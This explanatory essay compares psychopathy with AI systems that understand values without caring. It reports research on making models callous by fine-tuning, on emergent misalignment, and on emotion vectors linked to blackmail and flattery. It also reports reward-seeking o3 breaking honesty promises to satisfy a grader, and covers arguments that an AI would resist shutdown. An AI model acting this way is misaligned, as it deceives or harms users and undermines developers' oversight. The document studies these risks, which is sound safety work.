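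Psychopathic people also tend to have worse health, especially those with impulsive and antisocial traits. A fast strategy could still succeed if they had enough surviving children before illness or violence stopped them. Nobody has shown that this happened in the small societies where most human evolution took place, and Ene and colleagues found no studies of psychopathy in such societies today.

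Jurjako recounts an Inuit description of a *kunlangeta*, a man who lies, steals, does not hunt and takes sexual advantage of women while other men are away. Other hunters might push such a man off the ice when nobody was looking. Jurjako points out that the man could already have fathered children by then. That is possible, but a story about how one community dealt with such men cannot show that these men left as many descendants as other men did.

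### Wakefield's harmful dysfunction

Whether an evolved strategy could also be a disorder depends on the definition of disorder. In 1992 Jerome Wakefield proposed that a condition is a mental disorder only if it harms the person by the standards of their culture and results from an internal mechanism failing to do what natural selection favoured it for doing. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. The sound of its beating is a side effect, so a quiet heart that pumps well is not dysfunctional.

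Jurjako accepts for the sake of argument that psychopathy is harmful, since psychopaths often lose their freedom and their relationships, but he denies that anyone has shown that it involves a dysfunction. If selection favoured a weak response to other people's fear in a minority of people, that response is doing what it evolved to do. Wakefield thought this unlikely, but agreed that if it were true, psychopathy would be a normal, though troublesome, variation.

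Leedom and Hartoonian Almas reply that Blair's theory already describes a failed mechanism, because a victim's distress no longer stops the attack. The philosophers Thomas Nadelhoffer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue that an underactive amygdala would be dysfunctional even if it helped psychopaths have more children, because it would also shorten their lives. Jurjako answers that evolution often favors reproduction over long life. Testosterone, for example, may encourage young men to take fatal risks, but a normal level of it is not a disease.

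His answer shows that early death does not prove dysfunction. But both sides assume that psychopathic people have an unusual amygdala, and Deming's reviews found no consistent sign of one. Jurjako concludes that we should hesitate to call psychopathy a disorder until researchers disprove the adaptation hypothesis. Since that hypothesis has so little direct support, it would be just as reasonable to hesitate before calling it an adaptation.

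### Other possibilities, and blame

Psychopathy could be neither an adaptation nor a disorder if it is a by-product of normal variation, just as being very shy is not necessarily either. It could also be partly both. Pullman and colleagues accept that moderate psychopathic traits might be adaptive while extreme ones are dysfunctional, just as bones can be too dense. People could also reach the same PCL-R score by different routes, one through inherited fearlessness and another through a violent childhood or harmful mutations. Jurjako defends his conclusion only for Wakefield's definition of disorder, so psychopathy might still count as a disorder under another one.

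None of these answers would settle whether psychopathic people deserve blame. Jealousy probably evolved too, but that does not excuse a man who beats his wife. A disorder is not automatically an excuse either. Jurjako notes that courts consider a disorder only if it affects abilities that matter for responsibility. A severe fear of spiders is a disorder, but it does not excuse fraud. If Martin cheats a widow, his blame depends on whether he could understand why it was wrong and could have stopped himself.

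## How well psychopathy describes an AI that understands values without caring

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often use psychopathy to illustrate a danger. They imagine a machine that, like Martin, could work out exactly how much a widow would suffer if she lost her savings, and would take them anyway. The argument behind this picture has three steps:

1. An AI system can accurately model what people value.
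2. An accurate model of people's values does not by itself make the system act on them.
3. Making AI systems more capable will therefore not, by itself, make them safe.

Psychopaths are only a familiar example of the second step in this argument. The argument would hold even if they understood others less well, or cared about them more, than their reputation suggests.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the second step in *The Superintelligent Will* with his orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and argues that almost any level of it could go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent system might therefore have the final goal of counting grains of sand. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system, for example, could not hold a complicated goal.

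The thesis can be true even if motivational internalism is also true. If nobody can fully understand a moral truth without being moved by it, a machine might still plan very well without that understanding. But the thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not show that any particular AI will be indifferent to people. Bostrom also warns against expecting machines to have human motives, which is a reason not to picture them as human criminals.

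AI safety writers often use a story about a genie to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. The genie does know this, but it pursues the goal they actually gave it, which is slightly different. Telling it to do what they mean wouldn't solve the problem, because they would first have to build a machine that pursues what they mean, and do so before it was clever enough to help.

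Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues made the comparison with antisocial people explicit in 2023. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain the worry that developers have concentrated on cognitive empathy. A machine that can predict when people are most vulnerable but does not share their feelings could use its predictions to manipulate them.

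### Nerantzi's amoral calculators

Nerantzi gives the fullest account of what AI systems and psychopaths might have in common. She argues that both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and are good at finding ways to achieve their goals.

She means the "successful" psychopath, who has strong Factor 1 traits but is not especially impulsive or antisocial. Such a person resembles Martin much more than Dean. The AI she has in mind is the goal-directed agent of standard textbooks, which chooses whatever action best achieves the goal its designers set. If the goal is to win at chess, such an agent might blackmail its opponent.

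She also grants that psychopaths and AIs differ greatly. Psychopaths are conscious human beings, whereas there is not enough evidence that any AI is conscious or can feel pleasure and pain. Unlike psychopaths, the agents she describes cannot reconsider their goals. The two also lack moral emotions for different reasons. A psychopath lacks guilt despite belonging to a species that can feel it, while a machine may lack guilt because it feels nothing.

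Part of her evidence about psychopaths is weak. She relies on Blair's early work to argue that they treat moral wrongs as mere breaches of convention, but later researchers have not reliably found this deficit.

Nerantzi compares AI with psychopaths to examine criminal responsibility. Most legal scholars deny that an AI could be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. Yet courts convict psychopaths, who supposedly lack them too. If these emotions are necessary for responsibility, their absence should also count in a psychopath's favour. If the ability to reason about what to do is enough, lacking moral emotions is not in itself a reason to exempt an AI.

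Nerantzi does not choose between these positions or conclude that courts should convict software. Someone could also consistently hold psychopaths responsible but exempt machines, for example because psychopaths can suffer when punished. She accepts that such differences might justify treating the two differently. Her argument therefore works only against people who exempt AI because it lacks moral emotions. It also applies only to psychopathic people who lack those emotions, and a high PCL-R score does not establish that someone does.

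### Comparing the two property by property

| Property | Psychopathic people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Slightly worse than average on tests, if they differ at all | Language models do well on some tests of cognitive empathy |
| Emotion | Some weak responses, but anger and pleasure are largely intact | No established feelings, though models represent emotion concepts internally |
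| Goals | Ordinary human ones, such as money, sex and status | Depend on training and instructions, and may be unclear even to developers |
| Impulsivity | Common, especially with high Factor 2 scores | No clear equivalent |
| Learning history | A childhood among people, perhaps with little learning from their distress | Predicting text, then further training on scored answers |
| Self-interest | Concern for their own comfort, freedom and future | No established interests of their own, but many goals give a system a reason to keep running |
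| Response to instruction | Some respond more strongly to others' pain when told to empathise | Training makes them follow instructions, but it can also teach conflicting aims |

The comparison with psychopathy fails most clearly on self-interest. Nerantzi describes both psychopaths and AI agents as calculating their own interests, but a chess program that blackmails its opponent gains nothing for itself. It is more like a fanatically loyal employee than a swindler. Bostrom argues that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to preserve itself, because it could not achieve the goal if someone switched it off. Such an AI might therefore resist its makers without valuing its own existence as a psychopathic person does.

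People with psychopathy and language models are a little more alike in how they learn. When developers train a language model, a score plays the role that a victim's distress plays in Blair's theory. If an answer that upsets or misleads someone gets a high score, training makes similar answers more likely. The fault would then be in the scoring, whereas Blair's theory places it in the person who is learning.

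### What models say on questionnaires

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then hold conversations. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that several such models showed strong cognitive empathy on standard psychological tests but scored significantly below people on affective empathy. The comparison with psychopathy predicts this pattern.

A questionnaire is a strange way to measure affective empathy in a machine, though. On a question about whether other people's sadness makes the respondent sad, a model that says it has no feelings will score low, and one that has learned to sound warm will score high. Before any special training, the seven models that Lulla and colleagues tested had the reverse of the psychopathic profile. On scales from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.53 for sharing others' feelings and 3.62 for cognitive empathy.

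Researchers use the term "affective empathy" in different ways. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as producing a response that suits the other person's emotional state. A model or a swindler could do that without feeling anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a reply can identify a user's feelings correctly but sound cold, or sound warm but misread the situation. Neither mistake shows whether the user's welfare affects the model's later choices.

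Lulla and colleagues also tried to make models psychopathic by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Each example paired a statement from a personality questionnaire with the answer a very psychopathic person would give. They made other versions using questionnaires for narcissism (grandiosity) and Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), then tested all the versions with different questions.

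| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Psychopathic version | Machiavellian version | Narcissistic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 | 3.36 |
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.63 | 4.16 |
| Not enjoying others' suffering (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 | 2.39 | 3.17 |
| Approval of harm that neither rules nor consequences justify | 22% | 50% | 54% | 40% |
| Lies told for gain (of 3) | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.62 |

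The psychopathic version gave more callous answers, while its cognitive empathy score stayed about the same. But its training examples came from a psychopathy questionnaire, so researchers had in effect taught it to describe itself as callous, though not as bad at reading people. The Machiavellian version also scored higher on psychopathy than the psychopathic version, so the training seems to have produced a generally nasty character rather than an imitation of psychopathy.

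All of these results concern what the models said, and choosing to lie in a short written scenario is different from deceiving a real customer over several weeks.

### How quickly a model's character can change

Other teams have changed models' behaviour without using personality questionnaires. Lulla and colleagues describe research in which models fine-tuned on insecure code, or on wrong answers, began to produce toxic replies on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Lulla gives the example of a model that was trained on the false claim that Paris is the capital of Germany, then made racist remarks and talked about killing humans.

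One explanation is that models learn many kinds of character from human writing, and that a few bad examples, such as 64 questionnaire answers, can bring out an unpleasant one. Lulla and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can activate internal features linked to a "bad persona". Psychopathy is different because it usually begins in childhood and persists, rather than arising from a few examples.

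A model's character can also change in the other direction. When Lulla and colleagues trained models on the opposite answers, the models' average score for dark traits fell from 2.73 to 1.89. Lulla told Crable that only prompting models to be very kind had less effect and left them "kind of neutral". This may partly be because ordinary models already average 4.53 out of 5 for sharing others' feelings, so they have little room to score higher.

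### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can look at the activity inside a model instead of asking it about its feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They then found a pattern, or vector, for each emotion by averaging the model's internal activity for that emotion and subtracting the average across all the emotions.

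These vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, a message from someone who had lost his job and received an eviction notice activated the vector for "desperate" without containing that word. The vectors also responded when the researchers made a painkiller dose safe or dangerous by changing only the number in a sentence about how much someone had taken.

Sofroniew and colleagues then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity, its rating rose by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that would raise the chance of the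 model choosing it over an equally rated activity from 50 to about 77 per cent. Strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points, which would reduce the chance to about 15 per cent.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the comparison, in which a machine recognises emotions but they don't affect its behaviour. The same study found that emotion vectors influenced misbehaviour such as blackmail and flattery. Messages about a user's grief, fear or good news also activated the "loving" vector just before the model replied.

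However, a vector for "loving" may only help the model predict the words of a kind assistant, much as an actor uses knowledge of grief to play a widow. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity and do not claim that it feels anything. They use the phrase "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions this phrase because an internal pattern could affect a model's words without doing the jobs that emotions do in living things. Fear, for instance, prepares an animal's body to escape.

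### What models do when a grader and a developer disagree

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task as they intend, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what developers want.

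Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

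| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had information about both what its developers wanted and what the grader rewarded, and it mostly followed the grader. This behaviour is closer to the popular description of psychopathy than any questionnaire result, because the model acted against its developers' wishes instead of describing itself as callous. In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, a model ignored a user's request for an odd number because a note showed that the grader rewarded even ones.

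The resemblance has limits. The models had not received the safety training that developers normally add, so the result does not show how a finished product would behave. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation. A model might think about graders in coding tasks, which resemble its training, but not in ordinary conversation. Their method cannot show whether a model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

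The cause also differs from the one usually proposed for psychopathy. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points as training continued, so the model probably learned this behaviour because it was rewarded. A person with ordinary feelings might do the same if his bonus depended entirely on a badly chosen target.

### Whether imitating people prevents ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than people, will be ruthless. He argues that an AI can do impressive things either by imitating skilled people or by searching for whatever actions will produce a result. He thinks the second method leads to ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it. For example, a system that gets a penalty when people catch it lying will learn to avoid getting caught.

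People also pursue results, but Byrnes thinks evolution gave them social instincts that usually keep them from being ruthless. Nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into a machine. He largely exempts today's language models from this concern because he thinks they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless. He expects a superintelligence to need to rely on pursuing results instead.

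Commenters on Byrnes's essay objected that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, so current models no longer depend only on imitation. A model that starts by imitating people might also keep human-like goals when it later learns to pursue results. Byrnes replied that if such systems went on making discoveries for centuries, they would have to keep selecting ideas by their results, which would gradually dilute what they had learned from people.

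The o3 experiment suggests that the boundary between the two kinds of AI is less clear than Byrnes's exemption implies, because a language model that had learned from human writing still became more responsive to its grader. But the experiment offers only limited support for his prediction, since breaking a promise in a coding test is very different from not caring whether people live or die.

"Sociopath" is also a misleading name for the superintelligence he fears, which, unlike Cleckley's patients, would plan for the long term and let nothing distract it from its goal.

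### Building concern into artificial agents

If a machine is dangerous because other people's distress has no effect on it, developers might give it an artificial form of affective empathy. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this with two simulated agents, only one of which could reach food. At each step it could eat or pass the food to its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and the first agent learned to reduce a number that works like discomfort:

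D = D(own) + w × D(partner)

An agent's discomfort is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The weight w determines how much the partner's discomfort counts. Suppose the first agent has high energy and the partner has low energy. If the first agent eats, neither agent's energy level changes. If it passes the food, the partner's energy becomes high, but its own energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, so its own expected discomfort is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 ≈ 0.35.

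| Expected discomfort after one step | Eat | Pass the food |
|---|---|---|
| Partner does not count (w = 0) | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Partner counts half (w = 0.5) | 1.55 | 0.37 |

With w = 0, the first agent does better by eating, even if it can see that its partner is starving. Yoshida and Man found that agents hardly ever shared food when they could only observe their partner's state, but did share when that state also affected their own discomfort. Agents that had the shared discomfort but couldn't observe their partner's state passed food too often, while those with both passed it mainly when the partner needed it.

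The experiment clearly illustrates the difference between understanding and caring, but it shows little about how to produce caring, since the designers wrote the partner's welfare into the formula. Writing a formula for everything that matters to people would be much harder. In some versions, the first agent had to infer its partner's state from the partner's outward expressions. Such an agent might be satisfied by a partner that only looked well.

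In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose giving machines bodies that can be damaged and die. A vulnerable agent would try to keep its future options open. It would have a reason to protect other agents because they can help it do this, and it might eventually treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. Antonio Damasio, who worked on this proposal, told Crable that an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were "occurring to itself".

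This proposal is theoretical, and the comparison with psychopathy raises a problem for it. Psychopathic people have vulnerable bodies, but this does not make them care about others. A machine that protected its partners because they were useful could still exploit anyone who was not. A machine that valued its own survival might also resist being switched off even more strongly than one that needed to survive only to finish a task.

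There is also a moral objection to building a machine that could really feel pain, because it might suffer and developers could copy it thousands of times. *Artificial consciousness* describes a proposal to suspend research on conscious machines until 2050 for this reason. It also mentions researchers who have considered whether a machine could be conscious without suffering.

### Whether a trained character could amount to care

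Developers of language models mostly use a different remedy, which is to train a model to play an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. People who are more optimistic about AI think this may produce something that works like care. Human writing is full of people who comfort friends, regret lies and refuse to cheat. A model that has learned to predict such people could use that knowledge to act like them, and training can make that character its default.

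Some supporters of this view also reject the genie story. It seems to assume that programmers write a machine's goal by hand and get it slightly wrong, but nobody writes a language model's goals this way. Today's models usually understand what users mean and do it. On this view, the old argument correctly separated understanding from caring but exaggerated how hard it would be to get both.

Ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence for this, because a model aiming only for a high score would usually behave just as well. Højmark and colleagues add that training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model what graders reward in particular situations. Models can also recognise tests of reward-seeking. In another hand-picked transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user.

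Researchers could help settle the matter by repeating the same experiment on models with a trained character. They could teach a model that its grader rewards selling a confused widow an investment she does not need, while its developers want it to protect her. If the model still protected her, and did so in unfamiliar situations where it had no sign that anyone was checking, her interests would be influencing its choices, whereas a psychopath is supposedly unmoved by the interests of his victims.

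Some people would still deny that this was care. *Tool or Companion?* describes the view that an AI's empathy cannot be genuine, however authentic it seems. That may be right if caring requires feeling, and it would affect whether a machine deserves praise or whether a user should treat it as a friend. It matters less for the widow's savings, because a machine could reliably protect them without feeling anything, while a man who felt sorry for her could still take them.
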